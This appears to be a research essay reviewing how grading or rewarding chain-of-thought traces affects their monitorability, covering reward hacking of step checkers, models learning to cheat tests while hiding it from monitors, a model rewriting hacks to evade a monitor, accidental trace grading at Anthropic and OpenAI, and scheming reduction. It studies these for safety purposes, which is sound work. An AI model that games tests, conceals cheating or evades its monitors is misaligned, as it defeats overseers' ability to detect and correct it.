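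A simplified calculation shows why the penalty can look successful at first. Assume in each round the developer keeps the attempts that earn the reward and trains the model to imitate them. At the start, half of the attempts are honest and one in a hundred is a silent cheat.

| Rounds of training | Honest | Open cheating | Silent cheating | Share of cheats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 93% |
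| 1 | 86% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 9% | 21% |
| 5 | 46% | 0% | 54% | 10% |
| 8 | 7% | 0% | 93% | 10% |

In the first two rounds, training mostly removes open cheating, and honest work takes its place because silent cheating is still rare. After that, honest work competes only with silent cheating, which earns more than twice as much. A developer who saw only the monitor's flags would see them fall from about 47 per cent of attempts to 2 per cent after two rounds, then rise to only 9 per cent by the eighth round, when 93 per cent of attempts are cheats.

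Real training is less bleak than this because the model also gets better at honest work, which raises *q*. That may be why the model trained against the monitor never cheated as much as the original. A developer can also raise *d* by letting the monitor see the model's actions. The most direct remedy is to fix the tests so that the cheat no longer passes, which removes the reward for cheating without putting pressure on the trace.

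The calculation also depended on an independent measure of cheating. Because Baker and colleagues had built tasks in which a program could detect cheating, they could tell that it continued. As they point out, developers with such a measure for every task could stop training before concealment began and keep the early gains, but nobody has one for most tasks.

### Does a reward for true claims have the same effect?

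Rewarding a model for correctly stating that its draft has three sentences is quite different from penalizing it for mentioning a cheat. Suppose the model's draft for the harbour request has four sentences instead of three. The table shows how two possible trace rewards would score what the model writes next.

| The trace says | Penalty for admitting a fault | Reward for a true count |
|---|---|---|
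| "This draft has four sentences" | Loses reward | Earns reward |
| "This draft has three sentences" | No change | Earns nothing |
| Nothing about sentences | No change | Earns nothing |

The penalty applies only to the honest statement, whereas the reward for a true count is given only when the model states the count honestly. An accurate count also helps with the task, because a model that has counted four sentences can remove one before answering. The checker and the outcome reward therefore both favour the honest statement, so the model lacks the motive for concealment present in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

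This holds only if the checker rewards accurate reviews rather than favorable ones. A developer who wants every requirement confirmed might reward a review only when each line ends in "pass". The model would then lose its reward for reporting the fourth sentence, just as it did for admitting to a cheat.

Even a checker that rewards only accuracy could affect what else the trace reveals. Suppose the model copied its description of the town from a file it had been told not to open. The checks on sentences, commas and "harbour" neither reward nor punish mentioning this. But rewards for checked claims often come with a fixed format and a length limit, which favour traces that contain the required claims and little else. *Monitorability Is Trainable* shows that pressure on length alone can reduce what a trace contains. After 200 steps of training GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, a judging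 model's rating of how complete and readable its traces were fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on graduate-level science questions, but only from 3.96 to 3.87 on a broader set of questions.

A more speculative concern is that the model might learn in general that someone grades its trace. If OpenAI is right that training teaches a model to treat the trace as private, grading part of it could teach the opposite, and the model might become more guarded in the parts that nobody grades. There is some reason to expect the effects of training to spread like this, because *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can also make its traces look safe. But a model rewarded for accurate counts might become more candid about other things, and we can't tell from the incentives alone which is more likely.

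Training pressure on a trace can also lead a model to hide innocent reasoning. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model learned to solve simple equations and wrote out every step. When the reward included a penalty for traces that a monitor rejected, the model began to do necessary steps without writing them down. It often got them wrong, and its accuracy fell from almost 100 per cent to about 60. The penalty was evidently so strong that training favoured avoiding it over answering correctly. A reward for true claims wouldn't create that particular incentive, but the result is a reason not to let the trace reward outweigh the outcome reward.

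Before these experiments, researchers generally considered process supervision the safer approach because it rewards reasoning that people approve of. The research organisation Ought called it "safety by construction". Baker and colleagues argue that their results complicate this view, since including a monitor in the reward is itself a form of process supervision. They recommend keeping some outcome-based training so that models can reason with few constraints. This is a good objection to rewarding a trace for the absence of bad signs, but a much weaker one to rewarding facts that a program can confirm, though evidence on that approach is still missing.

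### The experiments closest to the question

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to reward a model for verified claims about its task and then measure how well a monitor detects misconduct that the claims don't cover. In the closest work, *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026) trained small vision-language models to answer questions about charts. In each reasoning trace, the model has to name the chart type, reconstruct the underlying data table, and derive the answer in steps. A program checks the chart type and the table against the correct versions. The derivation earns a reward for resembling a reference derivation, as measured by a model that compares the meanings of texts.

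Sinha and colleagues use "monitorability" to mean how easily someone can audit the trace. On charts unlike those in training, 31 per cent of the numbers the untrained model cited had no match in the chart's data. This fell to 26 per cent after imitation and 18 per cent after training with the full reward. GPT-4o also rated how well the traces broke the work into checkable steps, giving an average of 2.41 out of 5 for the untrained model and 4.36 after the full training.

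The judge's rating reached only 3.58 when training rewarded the chart type and table but not resemblance to a reference. Much of the improvement therefore came from rewarding traces for looking like good ones, although the fall in unsupported numbers suggests that some of it was real. Even though the reward checked the reconstructed tables directly, they contained more errors than the untrained model's on four of the five datasets reported, which an auditor who trusted the judge's ratings would have missed.

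The study also doesn't resolve the question about misconduct, because the models had no opportunity to cheat and Sinha and colleagues didn't report the judge's ratings for a model trained on answers alone.

Two other studies reward traces for being informative and then test monitors on them, but neither checks claims about the task. *Monitorability Is Trainable* rewards a trace for how much it raises the probability of the model's own output, compared with other traces sampled for the same prompt. Training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. In one experiment, the researchers started with a model they had trained to pass visible programming tests while hiding its failures from a monitor. The share of cheats the monitor caught rose from 1.4 to 37.4 per cent, so it still missed most of them, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. When a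 control model learned to write traces of the same length, the monitor caught 3.9 per cent of its cheats, so longer traces explain little of the gain.

The other study, *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained models to describe how additions to the prompt, such as suggested answers and incentives to deceive, affected their answers. Three training methods generally made it easier for a monitor to detect that an addition had influenced the answer.

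Such gains are hard to measure, because the model might have given the same answer without the addition. Suppose a suggested answer raises the share of responses that give it from 40 to 80 per cent, and the monitor flags 60 per cent of those responses. At least half of them occurred because of the suggestion, and the monitor could have caught anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent of the ones it caused, depending on which responses it flagged. Fu and colleagues report scores based on both limits. For one Qwen3.5 model on logic problems with suggested answers, training raised the score based on the upper limit by 12.45 points and lowered the score based on the lower limit by 6.22.

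Both studies are evidence that rewarding a trace doesn't always make it less useful to a monitor. But both used rewards for disclosure itself, and a reward for counting sentences correctly doesn't encourage a model to mention the forbidden file.

### How models exploit step checkers

A trace reward can also fail without the model concealing anything. The easiest way to exploit a checker often depends on how it combines the scores for each step. Suppose each claim about a harbour draft scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

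| Trace | Sum of scores | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four useful claims, one of them false | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| The same four claims plus 16 trivial truths | 19 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One trivial truth and nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the scores within a trace rewards padding even more than averaging them does. Averaging also gives full marks to a trace that makes a single trivial but true claim. Using the lowest score removes the reward for padding, but the safest trace is then one that claims almost nothing.

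Models in training have found all of these weaknesses. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with a reward for right answers plus the sum of a process reward model's step scores. The model learned to write many short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one response to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve" each scored above 0.9. The whole response earned a reward of 146.42, of which a right answer could account for at most 1. The model was less accurate after training than one rewarded only for right answers.

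Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so good steps earn nothing and poor ones get a negative reward. The second, Delta, rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. The intermediate scores cancel when these differences are summed, so extra steps can't raise the total without limit. Both fixes made training more stable. Clip still relies on the outcome reward to make the model attempt the problem, because a trace with no steps gets no penalty.

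Rewards that favour fewer or safer steps have backfired. In *Stop Summation*, one reward penalised responses with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into a single enormous step, so the step scorer had nothing to compare. In another case, the model replied with irrelevant text such as "Happy Birthday" or with nothing at all, and the scorer rated this highly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports empty replies with some scorers and single-step solutions with others.

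Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME competition using only the scores of a process reward model. With a reward model from the Qwen family, which scored each trace by its worst step, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error for a reward model to find.

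With a scorer called Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. AIME problems are very hard for such a small model, so the problem is the rising reward rather than the low accuracy. On new problems, the trained model's traces scored 0.641 on average, compared with 0.246 for the original model. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the trained model's traces without changing the mathematics, and the score dropped to 0.472. They conclude that 43 per cent of the gain came from style. The other 57 per cent wasn't necessarily better reasoning, since the answers hardly improved.

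The same experiment shows why testing a scorer before training isn't enough. Rewording ordinary solutions barely changed the scores from either family of scorer (by 0.02 or less on average), so a developer could reasonably have concluded that the scorers ignored style. Training then produced wording that raised the Skywork scorer's scores but that ordinary solutions seldom contain.

Some exploits involve the content of a response rather than its style. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model that had failed to solve its problem added a different problem with a finished solution, and the scorer gave the whole response full marks. Rewards from two of the study's scorers reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps.

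A second scorer can sometimes expose this kind of failure. *VeriGate* trained one model directly on the scores of a Qwen process reward model and another with its own method, which uses step scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. It then scored both models' traces with a separate scorer, Math-Shepherd.

| Training | Score from the training scorer | Score from the separate scorer | Right answers |
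|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| *VeriGate* | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The two models were about equally accurate on these hard problems, so the first model's much higher score from its own scorer reflected an ability to produce output that the scorer rated highly.

Combining several scorers doesn't always help. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent whose process reward kept rising after its success rate began to fall. The researchers trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but the models' scores all rose together. Scorers trained in similar ways probably share weaknesses, as the commercial judges of mathematical proofs did.

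### True claims that tell a reader nothing

Confident wording doesn't affect programs that check claims against the answer, which is a large advantage over learned scorers. Pronesti and colleagues cite reward hacking as one reason to replace neural judges with fixed rules. A fixed list of required claims, such as the one Kim and colleagues used for chess, also prevents padding and penalizes omissions.

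A ritual checklist would still pass the checker. After enough training, every trace for a request like the harbour one might end with "Sentences: 3. Harbour: sentences 1 and 3. Commas: 0." All the claims would be true, but the model could have settled on its answer long before writing them. The checker only compares the claims with the final text, so it would give this list the same full marks as a real review that had found and removed a comma.

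*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives some evidence that this problem affects step scorers in practice. The researchers identified steps that the model seemed to have written after committing to an answer. Cutting the trace off at one of these steps preserved or improved the answer more often than cutting it off at a comparable step elsewhere. They warn that process reward models may reward this fluent text rather than the computation that determines the answer.

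A reward for true claims might also change the answers. Simple text is the easiest to describe accurately, so a model could learn to write three very short sentences about the town because it rarely miscounts them. The description would be worse, even though it met every constraint and all the claims were true. This would be a milder form of the loss of quality that Yoon and colleagues found when they rewarded constraints on the answer.

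Developers can't rely on the training record to reveal such problems. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that prompts, responses, the checker's verdicts and everything calculated from them don't show which approved responses are correct and which are exploits. Developers need information from outside the reward to find the exploits. It can come from a program, like the one that detected altered tests for Baker and colleagues, or from people who read a sample of the traces and check the answers themselves.

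## Does leaving the reasoning ungraded keep it readable?

Baker and colleagues found that penalizing a model's trace can teach the model to cheat without mentioning it. Keeping the trace out of the reward, as some leading developers say they do, removes the most direct pressure on the trace. But rewards for the answer and training on text from earlier models can still change what the trace contains. Anthropic and OpenAI have also discovered that they graded some traces by accident.

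### What developers have committed to

OpenAI proposed the policy in March 2025, alongside its coding experiments. thezvi's blog post *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes OpenAI's advice against "strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models". OpenAI meant the advice to be provisional and hoped that researchers would find ways to train traces without teaching concealment. A year later, Korbak and Carroll described OpenAI's "ongoing commitment to not applying optimization pressure directly to the CoTs". In April 2026 OpenAI again wrote that it aims to avoid "strong" pressure, which leaves room for weaker pressure.

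Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar policy. With two exceptions, Anthropic doesn't "train against any chains-of-thought or activations-based monitoring". One exception is a set of fine-tuning examples from earlier models, which Anthropic had selected using filters that had access to the traces. The other is a technical error, described below. DeepSeek, by contrast, directly rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning trace in one language.

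A test by Anthropic shows how training against a monitor could make it worse at catching reward hacking. The company took transcripts of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect. With one attempt, the model lowered the detection rates, but every hack still triggered a severe warning. With up to ten rounds of five attempts each, and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it rewrote about 40 per cent of the hacks so that they no longer triggered one. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically harsh because the company doesn't train against the monitor.

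An ungraded trace can still influence training. Anthropic sometimes changes its training because of what its monitors find. To limit the resulting pressure, it recreates the problem in a separate, fixed test, develops a remedy against that test, and trains on a third set of data. It doesn't use the original monitors in this process. This is a sensible precaution, but a developer who keeps changing the training until the warnings stop is still selecting for models that don't trigger them.

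### How a reward on the answer reaches the trace

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which training on answers alone can make traces less revealing, which the researchers call feedback spillover. First, the same weights write the trace and the answer, so a model that learns to make its answers look safe may start to make all its text look safe. Second, the answer depends on the trace before it, so if safe-looking traces tend to lead to safe-looking answers, rewarding the answers reinforces those traces.

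Suppose a question comes with a hint that gives away the answer. Every response uses the hint and gets 1 point for being correct, but loses 1 point if its final answer mentions the hint. The final answer mentions the hint 60 per cent of the time when the reasoning trace mentions it, and 10 per cent of the time when the trace does not. Responses whose traces mention the hint therefore average 0.4 points, while the others average 0.9. As a result, GRPO favours traces that leave out the hint, even though the traces themselves are not graded.

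The standard formula for reinforcement learning contains both effects. For a request *x*, trace *z* and answer *o*, let *T* be the task reward and *P* the penalty, both computed from the answer alone. On average, training moves the model's weights in the direction

(*T* − *P*) × ∇log p(*z* | *x*) + (*T* − *P*) × ∇log p(*o* | *x*, *z*)

Each ∇ term is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of its piece of text, either the trace or the answer. In the trace's term, *P* discourages traces that lead to penalised answers. One remedy, reward targeting, removes *P* from that term, so both kinds of trace in the example would earn 1. The answer's term can also affect the trace, because the two share weights. A second remedy, mind and face, prevents this by having one model write the trace and another write the answer.

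The researchers tested these ideas on three tasks, averaging over ten runs.

| Task and model | Penalised in the answer | Effect on the trace | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer to a script that contains the right one (Qwen3-8B) | Mentioning the script's checking code | The monitor found fewer mentions of reading the script | Mentions and high reward both preserved |
| Factor the derivative of a polynomial (a 14B Qwen model) | Writing out the expanded derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it returned, with the same reward |
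| Answer a question whose hint gives the answer (Qwen3-4B) | Mentioning the hint | The trace mentioned the hint much less often | Mentions preserved, but reward close to zero |

The script and hint tasks are better evidence of concealment than the polynomial task. In the first two, the researchers chose the correct answer at random, so a model could get it reliably only by reading the script or the hint. If a model reliably answers correctly but its trace doesn't mention the script or hint, the trace omits something the model must have done. In the polynomial task, the penalised behaviour is writing something in the trace, so once that writing disappears, the model is no longer doing anything it could conceal. The researchers accept this, and treat the task as an example of answer training changing how a model reasons.

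The remedies also had limits in the hint task. Either one alone kept the hint visible in the trace but lowered the reward, and using both nearly eliminated the reward. In all three tasks, the model could succeed without writing down what it left out, so the results don't conflict with earlier findings that models struggle to hide reasoning they need.

The researchers conclude that training only on outputs is not a viable way to avoid obfuscation. Three small experiments can't establish that for frontier models, but the conditions for spillover are common. Developers routinely train assistants to give answers that look helpful and harmless, and most use the same network for the reasoning and the answer.

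### Losing information without any penalty

Traces can become less informative even when the reward covers nothing but the task. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* treats the problem as one of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the trace and *Y* the property a monitor looks for, such as whether the model cheated. The researchers prove that

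gain in the best possible monitor's accuracy ≤ √(2 × I(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

where the gain is over a monitor that reads only the prompt, and I is the information the trace adds about *Y*. If the trace adds 0.02 units, using natural logarithms, it can improve accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. A trace that contains information about the answer doesn't necessarily help, because the information may concern something else. A model could describe the structure of its code in detail and omit that the code works only on the visible tests.

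In the experiments, seven-billion-parameter Qwen models could earn the task reward by cheating:

- In MBPP, a set of short programming problems, code had to pass two visible tests but could fail a hidden third one.
- In BigMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, any negative number counted as correct.
- In Lean4, the model had to translate a theorem into Lean, but the reward tested only whether the result compiled, so a trivial statement would pass.

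A monitor read the prompt and trace and judged whether the model was cheating. When the model was trained with the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply in BigMath and Lean4. The traces contained seemingly genuine reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, but the answer then exploited the loophole. Adding a reward for passing the monitor made the monitor's accuracy worse in all three settings. In MBPP, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating.

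The researchers then added a reward for mutual information to the other two:

[log p(answer | its own trace) − log(average of p(answer | each trace in the group))] ÷ length of the answer

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three other traces for the same prompt. The average of all four is 0.3, so the difference between the natural logarithms of 0.8 and 0.3 is about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four traces, the difference would be zero. The reward doesn't require anyone to label cheating. With this reward, the MBPP model gradually stopped cheating and the BigMath model never started. The Lean4 model cheated much less but didn't stop, and the monitor's accuracy held up less well for that model.

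Accuracy is a poor measure for comparing these runs. A monitor that never flags cheating is fully accurate on a model that never cheats, and its accuracy falls as cheating spreads, even if the traces stay the same. The drop under the task reward is still convincing because the information measure also fell and the example traces show the mismatch. But the high accuracy with the information reward in MBPP and BigMath partly reflects a lack of cheating to detect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* started with a model that already cheated and hid it, so it is better evidence that such a reward can expose cheating, though its monitor still missed most of the cheats.

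A judging model also rated the final traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how completely the trace contains the reasoning behind the answer. Legibility was above 3.9 in every case. Coverage varied much more:

| Reward | MBPP | BigMath | Lean4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

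So a trace can stay fully readable while losing its value as evidence. Coverage is also an unreliable guide. Under pressure from the monitor, coverage doubled in MBPP and rose by more than a point in BigMath, even as the monitor became less accurate, apparently because the judge gave credit for more thorough cover stories.

The information reward also grades the trace, so a model could exploit it by copying its answer there. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B with prompts that revealed how the grading worked. Under the ordinary prompt, 3.8 per cent of traces contained the answer at least twice. This rose to 55.1 per cent when the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and to 26.0 per cent when the prompt described the formula more fully and explained how to exploit it. The researchers emphasise that a judge found explicit attempts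 to game the grader in only about 1 per cent of responses. The rise in copying is still a warning, because a model can learn a habit that raises its reward without discussing it.

Task rewards don't always have this effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) presents cases in which monitorability improved during RLVR, by amounts that depended on the difficulty of the training and test problems. That fits Yu and colleagues' finding that outcome rewards preserve the reasoning a model needs. The BigMath model needed no reasoning to put a minus sign in front of an answer, so nothing kept its plan in the trace.

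*Monitorability Is Trainable* argues that training can remove details that matter only to a monitor, because it shapes a trace to help produce a rewarded answer. The paper proposes a separate training stage to restore these details, in addition to the current policy of protecting traces from direct pressure. In one model whose traces had become less complete after training for brevity, this stage recovered 56 per cent of the lost quality on science questions while keeping 80 per cent of the savings in length.

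### When companies graded traces by accident

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read traces in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases the code included preference models, which score responses for quality and could have rewarded traces for looking good. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

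Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task unnoticed, the success rate among runs with long traces rose from about zero for earlier models to about 3.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than those models, so the rise can't be attributed to the error.

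Other tests were more reassuring. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did no worse, so it wasn't relying on a code hidden in the wording. Anthropic claims only that the model doesn't reliably hide step-by-step reasoning it carries out in the trace. The company has little confidence that any frontier model's trace fully accounts for its reasoning.

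This wasn't Anthropic's first such failure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two others. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples to the reward process, and these samples were concentrated near the end of training. The reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, had also been visible to the reward process, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether avoiding this was a priority.

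Redwood Research argues that the larger error should have been easy to find. Someone who examined 100 random inputs to the reward code, and knew what to look for, would probably have seen it. With 8 per cent of episodes affected, a random sample of 100 would include none of them only about once in 4,000 tries. A sample of that size would catch the smaller error at most 1 per cent of the time. An automated test could change only the trace and check whether the reward changed. Redwood Research guesses that building a process to catch most faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

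The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own traces out of training. OpenAI then built a system to detect trace grading, scanned its past training runs, and found that it had made the mistake too. It described its findings in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* and gave Redwood Research an early draft to review. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the language models used as graders, which helped to set the rewards, could read traces during the training of several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that could read traces scored 1.5 per cent of the training responses.

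To look for harm, OpenAI compared the rewards from graders that could see the trace with those from graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured difference. It also tracked its standard monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect of the grading on the score, but it didn't repeat the much more expensive training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Finally, it ran experiments that deliberately graded traces, and various amounts of this training didn't change the properties it measured. In all but one of these experiments, the grading affected more samples than it had in any of the released models. OpenAI concluded that the accidents were unlikely to have done substantial damage.

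### Can a small amount of grading do harm unnoticed?

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer estimates that the evidence removes about 80 per cent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that a tiny effect on each reward can add up over an enormous training run, and OpenAI doesn't publish how large its runs are.

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the affected responses from GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of gaining power, and that the grader marked down only those. They would be 0.0015 per cent of all responses, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which appears to be an arithmetic slip.) If the run covered ten trillion tokens, as Redwood Research guesses, about 150 million tokens would still be subject to this pressure. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of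 its reasoning stayed the same, and an average monitorability score would hardly change.

The comparison of graders couldn't rule this out. OpenAI checked whether a grader that saw the trace and one that didn't agreed about as often as two graders that didn't see it but had slightly different prompts. If the two graders without the trace disagreed 3 per cent of the time, an effect on 1 per cent of rewards could go unnoticed. Redwood Research suggests a more direct measure, the average change in reward caused by seeing the trace divided by the overall spread of rewards.

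Redwood Research's estimate of accumulated pressure on the reasoning trace assumes that small effects add up in proportion. If the trace accounts for one ten-thousandth of the spread in rewards, training on a million responses would change it about as much as training on 100 responses whose rewards depended entirely on the trace. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but says the companies' training teams probably know much more.

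OpenAI added answers to the review's most important questions before publication. Its staff also told Redwood Research that they considered the power-seeking scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. OpenAI's deliberate grading experiments partly address the question of scale, because the company knows how many samples the accidents affected and could compare that number with the number in the experiments. Redwood Research accepts this argument for the properties that OpenAI tested, such as how confident the trace sounds. But a rare admission of a bad motive might disappear after much less training, and OpenAI could test that directly by planting such admissions and grading them.

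If this had happened, a monitor might still catch a damaging action, since the model would probably have to reason about how to carry it out, but developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. The reviewer puts the chance that grading suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3 per cent. That is a modest risk for the models concerned, but the estimate depends on trusting OpenAI. A reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively would need much more information.

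Anthropic had conceded in its own report that the errors in its training, monitoring and security reflected a standard of rigour too low for more capable models. Redwood Research makes much the same criticism more urgently, because it expects companies to hand more of their development to AI systems that could overlook such errors or introduce them. It also notes that Anthropic's safety case didn't depend much on reading traces, so the company may be more careful with the parts that matter more to it. The criticism applies more strongly to OpenAI, which relies more on traces.

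### Why traces are getting harder to monitor anyway

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He guesses that this is largely because of training, but that accidental grading isn't the main cause. Claude doesn't distinguish sharply between its trace and its answer and sometimes reasons in the answer, so training on answers probably shapes both. This would be feedback spillover in a production model, though nobody has isolated the effect.

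Models can also pick up reasoning habits from earlier models. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some models at the start of that chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer that leaves every trace ungraded today could therefore still have a model affected by past grading. Redwood Research thinks that inheritance and spillover could easily matter more than OpenAI's small accident, and warns campaigners against focusing too much on banning grading.

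OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. Tomek Korbak, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, attributes the drop to "a jump in intelligence and not direct optimization pressure on CoT or architecture changes". A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), gives a broader list of causes. Pachocki reports there that models that predict text better can do more without writing out their reasoning, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over their reasoning traces. Working without a trace and controlling the trace are both imperfect proxies for monitorability, but based on the two together, OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

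*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) also reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program". A policy on grading can protect only against causes that involve grading, so it can't stop a model from becoming less dependent on its reasoning trace.

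### The case for training the trace's character

Some of the policy's drawbacks may lie in the model's motives. The post *If character consistency between CoT and output blocks matters for character robustness* begins by observing that Claude's traces read as though the assistant itself is thinking, while OpenAI's often read like a detached planner deciding what the assistant should say.

A model working on the harbour request might find a file it has been told not to open. It could reason, "The user asked me to leave this alone, so I will," or "The assistant is expected to leave this alone." Either way, it leaves the file closed and earns the same reward. But if reinforcement strengthens the reasoning behind a rewarded action as well as the action, rewarding the first trace strengthens the model's respect for the user's wishes, while rewarding the second makes it better at predicting what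 a good assistant would do. A model that relies on such predictions could behave worse when it sees no clear expectation or believes that nobody will check.

This argument implies that a developer should want the trace and the answer to show the same character, which leaving the trace alone may not achieve. The developer could reward traces for sounding like the assistant, or train the model to imitate many examples that do, much as deliberative alignment uses example traces that reason about safety rules. The post recommends neither method, but predicts that companies that depend on character training will have an incentive to use them, which would make traces somewhat harder to monitor.

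OpenAI staff who discussed the idea with the post's author replied that GPT models have a fairly robust character even though a detached planner seems to write their traces. The author answers that Claude's character seems even more robust, and that future models will need much stronger characters than either has now. Neither point is strong evidence, because the two companies' models differ in many ways besides the style of their traces.

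A developer might avoid the conflict by training character only in answers and hoping it spreads to the trace. The author doubts this would work, because OpenAI's models show little sign of it. If the character did spread completely, indirect pressure would have changed the trace a great deal, which raises the same worry about what a monitor could still learn from it.

The argument also assumes that the trace helps produce the action. If the model has decided to leave the file alone before it writes the trace, rewarding "The user asked me to" may reinforce only the habit of writing that sentence. Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiments show that this can happen, because a reversed decision often came with a new justification. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks where the model needs to reason in text, which are also the tasks where a developer has the most to lose by making the text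 less candid.

To support the case, someone would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks and answers, shaping the trace's character in only one of them. The trained traces wouldn't be evidence of better motives, since training would have produced the kind wording whether or not the motives had changed. The comparison would need an independent program to detect misconduct in unfamiliar situations where misconduct is rewarded and the model has no sign that anyone is watching. It should also measure how many of the remaining violations a monitor catches from the trace. If the trained copy opened forbidden files half as often but never mentioned doing so, the developer would face a difficult choice. If it opened them just as often, the training would have had no benefit.

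## Can reasoning be checked without spoiling it as evidence?

A developer can get many of the benefits of checked reasoning without basing the reward on the trace, by teaching reasoning by example, checking a separate text, training the model to judge other solutions, or running the checks only while the model is in use. These options all put less pressure on the trace than rewarding it would. Checking during use is the only one that leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the other three also need tests of whether the trace still works as evidence.

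### Teaching by example, then hiding the trace

Earlier safety training used written rules only to label good and bad answers, so a model had to infer the rules from many examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models the text of the rules and how to reason about it:

1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data.
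2. It adds the relevant rules to the prompts of safety-related requests and collects the responses, whose traces discuss those rules.
3. A judging model with access to the rules filters the responses. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided.
4. In reinforcement learning, the same judging model scores new responses. This time it sees the answers but not the traces.

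In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded request for a way to take payments that the police can't trace. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, compares it with the policy on helping people break the law, and concludes that it must refuse. OpenAI found that o1 resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. Those models also lacked o1's general training in reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the rules.

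OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a later, more demanding test of the method, carried out with the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. The work addressed scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing another aim. They trained o3 and o4-mini in a similar way on a short set of rules, the first of which forbids covert actions. OpenAI defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Other researchers independently built the 26 evaluations of covert actions so that they would differ from the training tasks.

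| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | 31.4% | 14.2% |

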